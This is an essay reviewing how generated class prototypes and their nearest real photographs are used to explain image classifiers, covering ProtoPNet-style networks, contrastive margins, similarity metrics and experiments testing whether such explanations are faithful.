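Printing the similarity score next to the pair wouldn't help much without a reference point. The collection in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* includes lesions that doctors photographed more than once, so high-scoring pairs can be checked for true matches. Of the 117,751 pairs of training photographs with a DINOv2 cosine similarity of at least 0.90, only 776, or 0.7%, showed the same lesion. At 0.97 or above, 96.2% did. The average training photograph had a neighbour with a similarity of about 0.90, so that score doesn't mean two photographs are nearly identical.

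A random sample of the synthetic lesions had an average similarity of 0.84 to the nearest training photograph, compared with 0.89 for real photographs that were not used to train the generator. A builder could make the same comparison for a prototype. For espresso, the builder would keep 200 photographs out of the collection, find the nearest match in the collection for each, and record the scores. If the prototype's score fell below 95% of them, the display should state that no photograph in the collection closely resembles the prototype. The builder would have to repeat this for every class, since a typical score for skin lesions would be unusually high for espresso.

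A very high score can be misleading too. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training photograph, and if that photograph is in the collection, the search will find it. The pair would look convincing, but the likeness would only show that the generator had copied the photograph. This was rare in the skin-lesion study, where 7 of 275,472 synthetic images reached a similarity of 0.97. A small training collection or a very specific prompt could make it more common, so a builder should preferably search photographs that the generator wasn't trained on.

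### Nearest-looking and most-activating photographs

Even a close match may not activate the class strongly, as photograph A showed. The builder can check this by running the classifier on the retrieved photograph, which takes a fraction of a second, and displaying its logit beside the prototype's. A viewer who saw 3.2 next to 0.78 would know that the photograph lacked something important.

Another option is to show the photographs with the highest logits for the class, much as *EPIC* does for single channels. Comparing these with the prototype is a better test because they need not resemble it. If the prototype shows a cup with a handle, but the ten highest-scoring photographs are close-ups of foam, the handle probably isn't needed for a high logit. A search for the nearest-looking photograph would have returned a cup with a handle and hidden this difference.

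However, the highest-scoring photographs can be manipulated. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, altered trained networks so that different, often unrelated photographs activated a unit most. The networks remained almost as accurate, and the units' synthetic images hardly changed. Geirhos and colleagues had done the reverse, changing the synthetic images without changing the responses to photographs, so either image in a pair can change with little or no change in the other.

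Nanfack and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show synthetic images are more robust, because they never tried to alter them. It does show a weakness in matching by appearance. If the synthetic image stays the same, a DINOv2 search will return the same photograph before and after the tampering, so the pair will still look consistent. Someone looking at the most-activating photographs would at least see that they had changed. Both experiments involved deliberate tampering, so they don't show how often the two kinds of image disagree in ordinary networks.

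One photograph is a small sample. A builder could instead compute every espresso photograph's logit and its similarity to the prototype, then calculate the rank correlation between the two. If the prototype shows what the classifier uses, and the metric captures it, photographs closer to the prototype should tend to have higher logits. A correlation near zero would mean that the prototype or the metric had failed, and repeating the calculation with a metric weighted by contributions could help show which.

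The most useful photograph may be one near the decision boundary, where one label changes to another, rather than one near the prototype. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of explanation by example, describes research from the mid-2000s that selected cases close to this boundary. A prototype made by maximising a logit usually lies far from any boundary, and the photographs nearest to it may too. Unlike those photographs, one that only just gets the label "espresso" can show how little foam is enough for that label.

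The survey also gives an example of what a real image can add when the search starts from the input. A network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images in the network's internal representation were labeled "0" but looked like sixes, which made the error understandable. A pair built from the class prototype for "0" would probably have shown two ordinary zeros.

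## Whether the visible differences are the ones the classifier uses

A viewer who sees a generated espresso beside its nearest photograph can easily list the differences. Only the synthetic cup has a handle, its foam is paler, and one table is wood while the other is marble. These differences may all be present and still have no effect on the classifier. The third premise is that the visible differences are the ones that change the output, which two pictures alone can't establish.

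### Why this class rather than another

People who ask why a classifier chose "espresso" usually have an alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this class rather than that one?" The quantity to explain is then the margin, the difference between two logits:

m(x) = h_espresso(x) − h_cup(x)

For the photograph with logits of 9 and 7, the margin is 2. A round rim that adds 3 to both logits doesn't change that margin, so it doesn't affect which of the two labels the classifier chooses.

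Heat-maps often don't show this distinction. *CASE* (2025) compared the maps for a classifier's two highest-scoring labels on the same photograph. Popular methods such as Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the same regions for both labels, even when the two classes had little in common. Such a map may correctly locate the cup without explaining why the classifier didn't choose the label "cup".

The prototype and its nearest real image usually get the same label, such as "espresso", so the pair doesn't include an example from another class. The differences between the two images show what can vary without changing the label. This is useful, but most viewers will want to know what would change it.

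### Several differences and one score

Suppose the margin is 4.0 for the prototype and 2.5 for the photograph, and the viewer has noticed five differences: the handle, the foam, the table, the camera angle and the slightly painted look of the synthetic image. If each difference contributes a fixed amount, the five amounts add up to 1.5, but that total isn't enough to work out any one of them. The handle might account for the whole gap or none of it, or it might contribute 3 while the camera angle takes away 1.5. Equal margins wouldn't prove that the differences are irrelevant either, because their effects could cancel.

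The effect of one difference may also depend on another. A handle might matter only when the camera angle hides the foam. Five differences that can each be present or absent give 2⁵ = 32 possible images, and the pair shows two of them. To separate the effects, a researcher has to make some of the other 30 and run the classifier on them.

We can calculate how much each feature in a network's last layer contributes to the difference in logit between two images. In the earlier example with three features, the prototype had a logit of 3.2 and photograph A had 0.78, a gap of 2.42. Each feature's share of the gap is its weight multiplied by the difference in its value between the two images. That gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for shape, 0 for colour and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for texture, so texture accounts for 99% of the gap. The calculation is exact for the last layer of a real network too, but the features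 there have no names, so a viewer would still have to find out what each one looks like.

### Colour or shape?

ProtoPNet, a prototype network, classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with patches of training photographs. When it matches two patches, a viewer can't tell whether the colour or the shape produced the match. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this ambiguity in prototype networks.

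ProtoConcepts represents each prototype as a ball in the embedding space instead of a single point, and shows several training patches that fall inside the ball. The network gives every patch in the ball the same similarity score, so differences between these patches don't affect the score, and viewers can concentrate on what the patches share.

For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, the patches from ProtoConcepts suggested a broad concept: a grey head and its transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat and white on the breast. ProtoPNet showed only a patch with a red throat, which looks like a complete explanation because the red throat distinguishes males from females.

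Ma and colleagues also ran a user study in which participants saw explanations for a classifier's two highest-scoring classes and had to say which class it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% with one, where guessing would give 50%. Showing a single patch per prototype therefore barely helped, even though these networks decide by comparison.

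In ProtoConcepts, the classifier itself treats the patches in a ball as equivalent. Adding more photographs to a paired explanation wouldn't guarantee this, because five photographs chosen by a general metric such as DINOv2 might all show a brown disc and still get very different logits from the classifier. A builder could get closer to ProtoConcepts by choosing photographs that have nearly equal margins but otherwise look as different as possible.

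### Measuring one characteristic at a time

Nauta and colleagues don't leave viewers to infer the relevant property. They alter photographs and measure the effect on ProtoPNet's similarity scores. Each photograph gets five altered copies. One has shifted hues, one has its shapes warped along a wave, and one has its fine texture smoothed away by a noise filter. The other two have lower contrast and lower saturation. The importance of a characteristic is the fall in similarity to the prototype:

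importance = g − ĝ

Here g is the score for the original photograph and ĝ is the score for the altered one. If the score falls from 3.0 to 1.2 after the hue change but only to 2.9 after the warp, hue has an importance of 1.8 and shape has an importance of 0.1. The overall importance is an average over all training photographs, with more weight given to those that resemble the prototype, because altering a photograph that lacks the relevant part would not change the score.

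Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five alterations until each moved the photographs the same average distance in the network's embedding, so that a drastic hue change would not seem more important than a gentle warp just because it was stronger. The matched alterations may still look unequal to a person. If hue has little effect on a network's embedding, the colour change has to be more obvious to cover the same distance.

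They applied the method to a ProtoPNet that identified 200 bird species with 78.3% accuracy. For one prototype, which showed a webbed foot, hue was the main characteristic and shape had little importance, although most people would have assumed that the webbing mattered. Photographs of other species that matched this prototype closely showed red feet, not webbed ones. Another prototype seemed to represent a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds because the network was responding to dark and light stripes around the eye.

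Both prototypes were patches of real photographs that the classifier used, so synthetic images did not cause the misreadings. A viewer of a paired explanation has less evidence to work from, because the classifier's decision may not depend on either picture.

Nauta and colleagues point out that smoothing the texture can also slightly alter shapes, so the five scores aren't fully independent. The scores also don't cover background, pose or missing parts. They also report that the overall scores didn't differ significantly between training and test photographs, but their p-values are tiny, which would ordinarily mean that the scores did differ. The examples of the feet and the eyes are more convincing evidence, because other photographs confirmed them.

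The same alterations would work for an ordinary classifier if the builder measured the margin instead of the similarity score. The display could then show, for example, that shifting the foam's hue lowers the margin by 1.2 and warping the cup lowers it by 0.1.

### Large changes that leave the decision alone

Viewers pay most attention to the largest differences, but these may not affect the classifier's decision. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with generated images called alterfactual explanations, which change an input as much as possible while keeping the decision and the distance from the decision boundary the same. A counterfactual explanation instead makes the smallest change that produces a different decision.

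Their example is a system that decides who gets a loan. A counterfactual might show that a rejected applicant would have got the loan with a higher income, but this doesn't rule out that gender also affected the decision. An alterfactual shows the same applicant with a different gender and the same result.

Mertes and colleagues trained an image generator to produce alterfactuals and counterfactuals for a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. The alterfactuals had an average structural similarity of only 0.32 to the originals, yet 96.2% of them kept the same label. The counterfactuals had an average similarity of 0.90, and 87.7% of them got the other label. The alterfactuals changed features such as the colour of the shoe and the width of the boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft. In these images, the larger visible differences mattered less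 to the classifier than the smaller ones.

The generator was trained to produce these results, so they prove that large differences can be irrelevant but not that they usually are. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the distance from the boundary constant doesn't rule out relevant changes in the pictures. For example, a wider shaft could raise the score for "ankle boot" while a darker colour lowers it by the same amount.

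In one study, 131 participants predicted the classifier's decisions on eight pictures of shoes. Those who saw alterfactuals, alone or together with counterfactuals, did better than those who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation, but they were no better at judging which features mattered. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what separates boots from sneakers, since even the group without explanations judged the features well. Training pushed each alterfactual to resemble the class that the classifier had chosen, so participants may have made better predictions simply by recognizing that class in the picture.

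A prototype and its nearest photograph form a rough alterfactual if they have the same margin, because their differences together leave the margin unchanged. A builder could make this explicit by adding a picture of the same cup on another table, from another angle, with the margin printed underneath.

### Predicting errors from prototypes

Tagade and Rumbelow provide the best evidence that people can learn something true about a classifier from a generated prototype. They looked at two of their prototypes for ResNet-18, made a prediction from each, and tested the predictions on new photographs.

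The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so the researchers predicted that the classifier would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat square hat worn at graduations, had a much weaker face, so they predicted that the classifier would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph contained a face.

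| Photographs | Correct | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns on lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | not given |
| Gowns on darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | not given |
| Mortarboards without faces | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with faces | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both predictions were correct, though either could have failed. This is stronger evidence than most work on generated prototypes provides, since most of it judges the images by how they look.

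The result for gowns is statistically weak, however. Tagade and Rumbelow collected 50 photographs for each group, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.094

The gap of 12.5 percentage points is about 1.3 standard errors. If the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in nearly one test in five. The figures are also inconsistent, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. With 40 photographs per group, both percentages would give whole numbers (29 and 24), but the gap would then be only 1.2 standard errors.

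The mortarboard result looks stronger, although the paper doesn't give the group sizes. The 21.8-point gap would be about two standard errors if each group had 24 photographs, and about 2.6 if each had 40.

Neither test isolates the feature it is about. Tagade and Rumbelow kept the two sets of gown photographs roughly similar in quality, setting and size, but the sets showed different people, presumably with different gowns, backgrounds and lighting. A black gown also contrasts less with darker skin, so the classifier could be responding to the outline of the collar rather than to skin tone itself. The people affected would face the same lower accuracy either way, but somebody trying to correct the classifier would need to know which feature caused it.

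It is also unclear how much the prototype contributed to the prediction. Tagade and Rumbelow inspected ImageNet and found lighter-skinned people over-represented. Anyone who knew that could have made the same prediction without a prototype. Also, any face in a prototype must have some skin tone, whether or not skin tone affects the logit.

The mortarboard photographs with faces contained no gowns, which removes the most obvious confound. But a worn hat usually appears with hair and shoulders, and it may be tilted and smaller in the frame. A smaller hat could explain why the probability of "mortarboard" fell by 0.10, but not why the probability of "academic gown" rose by 0.20, with half of that increase coming from the other 998 classes. Because the rise was predicted for this specific class, it is better evidence than the fall in accuracy alone. Still, anything typical of a graduation portrait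 could have the same effect as the face. Covering the faces in the same photographs would help show whether they are responsible.

The mortarboard prediction came from comparing the prototypes of two classes, without using a nearest real image. It is therefore better evidence for showing viewers a rival class than for the paired explanation.

### Comparing rival classes

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) introduces a systematic way to compare two classes. To explain one class, the method takes about 500 photographs that the classifier assigns to that class, keeps the activations that raise the class's logit, and reduces them to four recurring patterns, called concepts. It illustrates each concept with small crops from training photographs.

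For two similar dog breeds, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky, the crops looked almost the same and mostly showed dogs' faces. Herdt and Otero Baguer stacked the four malamute crops into one picture and ran the classifier on it. The classifier gave "Siberian husky" a probability of 0.42 and "Alaskan malamute" only 0.26, even though the crops were meant to explain the malamute class.

They then trained a simple linear classifier to separate the activations that support one breed from those that support the other, and extracted new concepts from the malamute side. Three of the four now showed grass, and the stacked picture got a probability of 0.81 for "Alaskan malamute". Grass shouldn't distinguish two breeds of dog, so they tested it directly. They pasted various images into the corner of 128 photographs that the classifier had labelled as huskies:

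| Pasted image | Average probability of "Siberian husky" | Average probability of "Alaskan malamute" | Husky divided by malamute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.165 | 0.080 | 2.1 |
| Black patch | 0.143 | 0.071 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 | 1.2 |
| Dog's tail | 0.162 | 0.155 | 1.0 |
| Dog's head | 0.444 | 0.325 | 1.4 |

Any pasted image hides part of the photograph, and the black patch measures the effect of that alone. The black patch barely changed the balance between the breeds, whereas grass clearly shifted it towards the malamute. The effect is modest, the averages are reported without margins of error, and a patch of snow or carpet would have been a better comparison for grass than plain black. Still, this test comes closer to isolating one difference than the tests with gowns and mortarboards.

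The last column, calculated from the other two, gives a rough idea of the margin, because for a single photograph the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The dog's head raised the malamute's probability far more than any other feature did, but it also raised the husky's, so the tail and the grass shifted the balance between the breeds more. Someone looking at a malamute prototype would focus on the head and miss much of what this classifier uses to tell the two breeds apart.

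Herdt and Otero Baguer also used stacked crops to check their explanations of single classes. In the strictest version, they used only crops that the classifier assigned to other classes, as it did the photographs they came from. For "basketball", the classifier labelled one crop as a jack-o'-lantern, two as volleyballs and one as a horizontal bar. It labelled the stack of all four as basketball with a confidence of 0.96. With only two of the crops, a numbered jersey and feet on the floor of a sports hall, its confidence was 0.87. Across ImageNet, a standard ResNet50 gave the stacked picture the intended label for 911 of the 1,000 classes.

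This is good evidence that the selected crops together are sufficient for the label, but not that they are necessary, because the classifier might recognise most photographs of basketball by the ball. The success rate is also high partly because ResNet50 averages its last layer's activations over all positions before it calculates the logits. If each crop supplies one part of the usual activations for "basketball", a stack of four will produce roughly the right average.

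The test therefore does not show which visible part of a crop matters. Herdt and Otero Baguer note that a crop of a dog's head might stand for the whole head or only the nose or eyes. They also advise against trusting the explanation of any class that fails the test. The same rule would suit paired explanations, since a builder can easily check whether the features viewers name are enough to produce the label.

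### Weights and differences

Some methods mark the relevant parts of a comparison automatically. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) produces a heat-map of how one image differs from a group of reference images. The paper's motivating example is a student who fails a language test. The student writes as well as those who passed but reads much worse, so reading is the better explanation for the failure. A method that measures only influence would pick out writing instead, because writing has the greatest influence on the test result.

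DiffCAM calculates the importance of each feature as

w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

Here z is the image's list of features, μ is the average list for the reference group, and S measures how much the features vary within the group. If the features vary independently, each one's importance is proportional to its difference from the average divided by its variance. Suppose a cup stands on marble while most reference cups stand on wood. If the table feature differs from the average by 0.6 and has a variance of 0.04, the result is 15. If the foam feature differs by 0.3 and has a variance of 0.09, the result is 3.3. DiffCAM would give the table more than four times the importance of the foam, even if the classifier's weight for tables were zero.

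The formula contains neither the logit nor the classifier's weights. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method also works with networks that produce no labels. As an explanation of a decision, however, it may mislead. It correctly leaves out the student's writing, which has a large weight but no difference, but it may highlight the table, which has a large difference but no weight. Neither explains the result, and multiplying the weight by the difference, as in the example with photograph A, gives zero for both.

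Li and colleagues tested their maps by replacing the highlighted pixels in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measuring how far the predicted probability fell. DiffCAM did about as well as established heat-map methods, so what makes an image stand out from others is often what the classifier uses. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang et al., 2025), another heat-map method based on comparison, did better than its baselines in a test that masked the top 5% of pixels. These tests only confirm where the evidence is. If masking the foam lowers the score, a viewer still doesn't know whether its colour or its speckle was responsible.

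Karolczak and Stefanowski call the features that their method highlights in tables "alike parts". The name is slightly misleading, because the features must be similar in importance but can differ in value. In one example from a diabetes dataset, the method highlighted glucose although the patient's value was 100 and the prototype's was 152. They also square the importance scores, which removes the sign. If the method were applied to images, a handle might add 2 to the prototype's logit while its absence subtracted 2 from the photograph's. Both scores would become 4, and the display would mark the handle as something the two images share. Keeping the signs would avoid this error. The published experiments used tables and random forests, so it is unclear how well the method would work on photographs.

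### Look-alikes with a weak response

Another solution is to choose a more informative photograph. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images to name individual neurons. It pairs an image that activates a neuron strongly with the most similar image whose activation is below the neuron's average. For example, a neuron that responds to cartons is easy to mislabel as a "cat" neuron, because cats like to sit in cartons. If a similar picture of a cat without a carton activates the neuron only weakly, this shows that the cat isn't what the neuron responds to.

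They also remove the shared content mathematically. If a and b are the embeddings of the strongly and weakly activating images, both scaled to unit length, the corrected embedding is

v = a − γ(a · b)b

The setting γ runs from 0 to 1 and controls how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose the embedding has one number for "carton" and one for "cat", with a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0, 1). Before the correction, "cat" is the better label. With γ = 0.5, v is (0.6, 0.4), so "carton" is better. High values of γ can also remove part of the right concept if it overlaps with the shared content. To check a label, Bouanani and colleagues generate new pictures from it and measure whether the neuron responds, which tests the label on images other than those used to produce it.

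The method labels individual neurons and doesn't explain whole decisions, but its search could be used for a paired explanation. The builder would show the low-margin photograph nearest to the prototype, instead of the nearest photograph overall. This pair would contain at least one difference that lowers the margin, while an ordinary pair may contain none. If the pair contained several differences, the viewer still wouldn't know which of them lowered the margin. ABELE's counter-exemplars serve a similar purpose but are generated pictures.

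### Changing one thing and measuring the result

To find out, the builder has to run an experiment on the classifier. The methods above supply the parts of a suitable procedure:

1. State the difference in words before measuring anything, including the rival class and the expected direction. For example, "a handle raises 'espresso' relative to 'cup'".
2. Take a set of real photographs and change only that feature. Here the builder would remove the handle from each cup and leave the rest of the picture alone.
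3. Measure the margin between the two logits before and after the change.
4. Make an equally large change that should be irrelevant, such as removing a handle-sized piece of the saucer's edge, and measure the margin again.

Suppose the average margin over 50 photographs is 2.0, and it falls to 1.1 without the handle and to 1.8 without the piece of saucer. The 0.2 drop without the saucer piece probably comes from editing the picture at all, so the handle itself accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 drop. If this effect has a standard deviation of 1.4 between photographs, its standard error is 1.4 / √50, or about 0.2, so the effect is 3.5 standard errors from zero. Fifty photographs are enough here because each one is compared with an edited copy of itself. The test with gowns compared different people, so every other difference between the photographs added noise.

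Logits are better than probabilities for this purpose. If "espresso" and "cup" share nearly all the probability, a fall from 99.9% to 99.7% for "espresso" looks trivial, but the margin between the two logits falls by 1.1.

The hardest part is changing only one feature of the image. An image generator that removes a handle may also smooth the table behind it, so the builder should subtract the edited photograph from the original and check where they differ. The control edit should also disturb the network about as much as the main edit does, and matching their areas isn't enough, because two edits of the same area can have very different effects on the network. One way to match them is by distance in the embedding, which Nauta and colleagues used to equalise their alterations.

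A feature can matter even if removing it has little effect. If a photograph shows both the handle and the foam, either might be enough for the label, and removing one would then change little. The builder can test this with four versions of each photograph: the original, one without the handle, one without the foam, and one with neither. If the margin is 2.0 for the first three and 0.3 for the last, the classifier uses both features, although removing them one at a time would suggest that it uses neither.

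## Classifiers that decide by comparing images with prototypes

An ordinary classifier needs such experiments because it never compares a photograph with the pictures in the pair. A prototype network calculates its scores from comparisons of this kind. The paired format is most likely to be faithful for these networks, since the viewer and the classifier are supposed to be comparing the same things.

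### Prototypes decoded into pictures

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built such a network for handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image of 28 by 28 pixels into a code of 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each of them another list of 40 numbers, and calculates the squared distance between the image's code z and every prototype pⱼ:

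dⱼ = ‖z − pⱼ‖²

Each class's logit is a weighted sum of these distances. In the simplest version, every class has one prototype, and the class's logit is the negative distance to that prototype. An image with a squared distance of 2 from the "espresso" prototype and 5 from the "cup" prototype gets logits of −2 and −5, so the probability of "espresso" is about 95%.

A decoder turns codes back into pictures, which means it can also draw the prototypes. Training minimises the sum of four quantities:

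1. the classification error;
2. the difference between the training images and their decoded copies;
3. the distance from each prototype to the nearest training image's code;
4. the distance from each training image's code to the nearest prototype.

Each prototype needs to stay near a training image because a point far from all of them might decode into a meaningless shape when displayed. In effect, training includes a search for the nearest real image, as measured by the network's own distance. The network identified 99.22% of the test digits, and a similar network without the prototypes or the decoder identified 99.23%.

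Li and colleagues also distrust activation maximisation because of its regularisers. Their method avoids this problem for the distances, since each distance affects the logits by a known amount, but it does not entirely avoid it for the pictures. The decoder plays no part in classifying an image, so replacing it after training with one that produces quite different pictures would leave every prediction unchanged.

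### Prototypes taken from photographs

ProtoPNet, the network from *This Looks Like That* (2018), needs no decoder because each of its prototypes is a small part of a training photograph. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid, often 7 by 7, with a list of numbers at each position.
2. The prototype layer measures the squared distance d² between every position's list and every prototype, and converts it into a similarity score.
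3. For each prototype, the layer keeps only the highest similarity at any position. This is the prototype's activation.
4. The final layer multiplies the activations by class weights and adds them up to get the logits.

The similarity score is

s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 10 gives 0.1, so only close matches count for much.

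At first, ProtoPNet's training can place the prototypes anywhere in the embedding. It then replaces each one with the numbers from the nearest patch in any training photograph of the same class, and readjusts the final weights. This replacement changes the classifier itself, whereas retrieving the nearest real image in a paired explanation changes only what is displayed. The patch ProtoPNet displays produces exactly the numbers that the network compares with new photographs, so no separate similarity metric is needed to link the two. Moving the prototypes may reduce accuracy somewhat. On photographs of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within three percentage points of a comparable ordinary network's.

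*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on networks of this type, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the final layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. Whether people find the prototypes meaningful depends on what the network has learned to encode, which only experiments can determine.

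### Generated pictures as the standard of comparison

*Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* describes a classifier that uses generated pictures in the decision itself. A language model writes ten descriptions of each class, and Stable Diffusion draws a picture from each description. CLIP's image encoder then produces an embedding of every picture, combining the whole picture with smaller crops. The average of the ten embeddings is the class prototype. A photograph with the embedding x gets the score

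S = x · (g₁ + … + g₁₀)/10 = (x · g₁ + … + x · g₁₀)/10

and the class with the highest score wins. Because the two expressions are equal, a display could state exactly how much each of the ten pictures contributed.

With the largest encoder tested, the method correctly classified 59.7% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 56.5% for a version without the detailed descriptions and crops. The method's developers acknowledge that it is less accurate than the usual way of using CLIP, which compares photographs with text.

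In this design, the image generator's tendencies become part of the classifier. If Stable Diffusion puts a handle on all ten espresso cups, the classifier actually compares photographs with cups that have handles.

An explanation should include even a mistaken picture if the classifier used it. For the dog breed "Boxer", the language model could describe a human boxer in red gloves. A viewer who saw that picture beside a photograph of a dog would suspect a software fault, but it would correctly show what the classifier had used. The developers also tried replacing pictures that obviously showed the wrong kind of thing. Accuracy on the pet photographs rose from 77.4% to 78.0% with the largest encoder, but fell from 67.2% to 65.7% with another. A picture that makes no sense to a person can evidently do the classifier little harm, or even help it.

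Each of these designs compares lists of numbers rather than pictures as a viewer does. The pictures show where those numbers came from or what a decoder generates from them.

### Alike to the network but not to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested both directions of this condition on photographs of 200 bird species.

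In one experiment, the researchers started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it matched to a sensible place, such as a bird's head. They then adjusted the pixels to lower the similarity there and raise it elsewhere, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which was too little for people to see. In one example, the network then matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than before, and still named the right species.

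To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move the match for each of the five most active prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They succeeded with at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, and in 93.0% for one based on ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively.

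Somebody has to craft the noise, so these figures don't tell us how often ordinary photographs produce absurd matches. A second experiment needed no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 alone. Something similar could happen by accident if the photographs came from two sources. They then tested the networks with and without the same compression:

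| Network inside ProtoPNet | Accuracy with compression as in training | Accuracy without compression |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The same designs reached 75.8% to 79.6% when none of the photographs had extra compression. The compression probably made the task easier because it revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. Removing the compression from a test photograph sharply lowered its similarity to the prototype that had matched best, although the two versions of the photograph look almost the same to a person.

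The explanation didn't reveal this. It showed part of one bird beside a similar-looking part of another, so a viewer would have thought the plumage or head shape was the reason. The prototype's photograph did contain the compression traces that decided the classification, but people could barely see them. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, the ResNet-18 version identified 76.3% of the uncompressed photographs. The similarity scores also became steadier, though the problem didn't disappear completely.

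### Birds explained by cars

ProtoPNet is appealing largely because it replaces each prototype with a real patch, so viewers can see that the network compares birds with parts of birds. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how much it matters to the network that the patches show birds. They trained ProtoViT, a later design in which a prototype can combine up to four small patches, on the same 200 bird species. They then searched photographs of cars for the patches closest to each prototype in the embedding, replaced the bird patches with these, and trained the network further. For comparison, they also used birds from 13 classes that the network had not been trained to recognise.

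| Network inside ProtoViT | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the two larger networks, replacing birds with cars lowered accuracy by no more than 2.5 percentage points. The careful search helped keep the loss small. When Baniecki and Biecek simply gave the training procedure car photographs to use in its own replacement step, accuracy on the birds was between 68.6% and 77.1%.

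One explanation for a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, matched the bird's eye to a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to match orange feathers to orange paint, or black wings to black doors. Baniecki and Biecek warn that these descriptions are guesses, since a person looking at two matched patches will usually find something the patches have in common.

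The car explanations are faithful in the strict sense, because this network does calculate its scores from similarities to embeddings of car parts. But a person who sees a bird's eye matched to another bird's eye would conclude that the network recognises eyes. The headlight example shows that a network can be almost as accurate with a prototype that isn't an eye, so a sensible-looking match is weak evidence of what the network recognises. Ordinary training doesn't put cars in a bird classifier, and designs such as PIP-Net, which never replace their prototypes with real patches, aren't open to this particular manipulation.

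### Distances from arbitrary points

A ship's distances from several lighthouses fix its position, whatever the lighthouses look like. Similarly, even if the prototypes show cars, a few thousand similarity scores may locate a photograph in the embedding precisely enough for the classifier to identify the species using its final weights, which would explain why the substitution works.

The calculation is easiest to follow for the digit network's squared distances. Suppose that the embedding is a single number z and the network has two prototypes, at 1 and 3. If the margin between two classes is the squared distance from 1 minus the squared distance from 3, it equals

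(z − 1)² − (z − 3)² = 4z − 8

Now move the prototypes to 0 and 4 and halve the weights:

½z² − ½(z − 4)² = 4z − 8

Every image gets the same margin as before, but a decoder would draw different prototypes.

García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025), in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, found a more extreme case of this freedom. They extended the design of Li and colleagues to several layers of prototypes and reached 98.05% accuracy on handwritten digits. They then copied the deepest layer's prototypes into a network with one prototype layer, froze them and trained everything else. The accuracy was about the same. When they froze random numbers instead, the accuracy was still comparable and the decoder still produced sharp digits.

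The random numbers contained no information about digits, so the rest of the network must have adapted to them. Training pulls the codes of real images towards the prototypes, and the decoder learns to draw whatever images end up nearby. A clear picture of a 7 is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything typical about sevens, though the picture may be accurate in the sense that real images of a 7 do lie close to the prototype that decodes into it.

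The same paper may contain the best counterexample to the paired format. García-Cuesta and colleagues trained a network to separate zeros from all other digits. It had four frozen prototypes, copied from a deeper network, and its accuracy was 99.83%. One prototype decoded into a clear 0. The 12 test images closest to it in the embedding were all well-formed zeros, and the network classified every one correctly. The generated 0 and its nearest real 0 would look like a perfect pair.

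However, the final weights linked this prototype more strongly to "other digits" than to "zero", with an association of 66% when converted to a probability. All else being equal, being closer to this picture of a zero counted as evidence that an image was not a zero, and the other prototypes had to outweigh it. The metric was the classifier's own, the prototype was recognisable and the real image matched it, yet a viewer would have got the direction of the effect wrong. Printing the weight beside the pair would have shown this. With many prototypes, though, a single weight can still mislead, because the result depends on all the weights together.

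### Which part of the picture the score comes from

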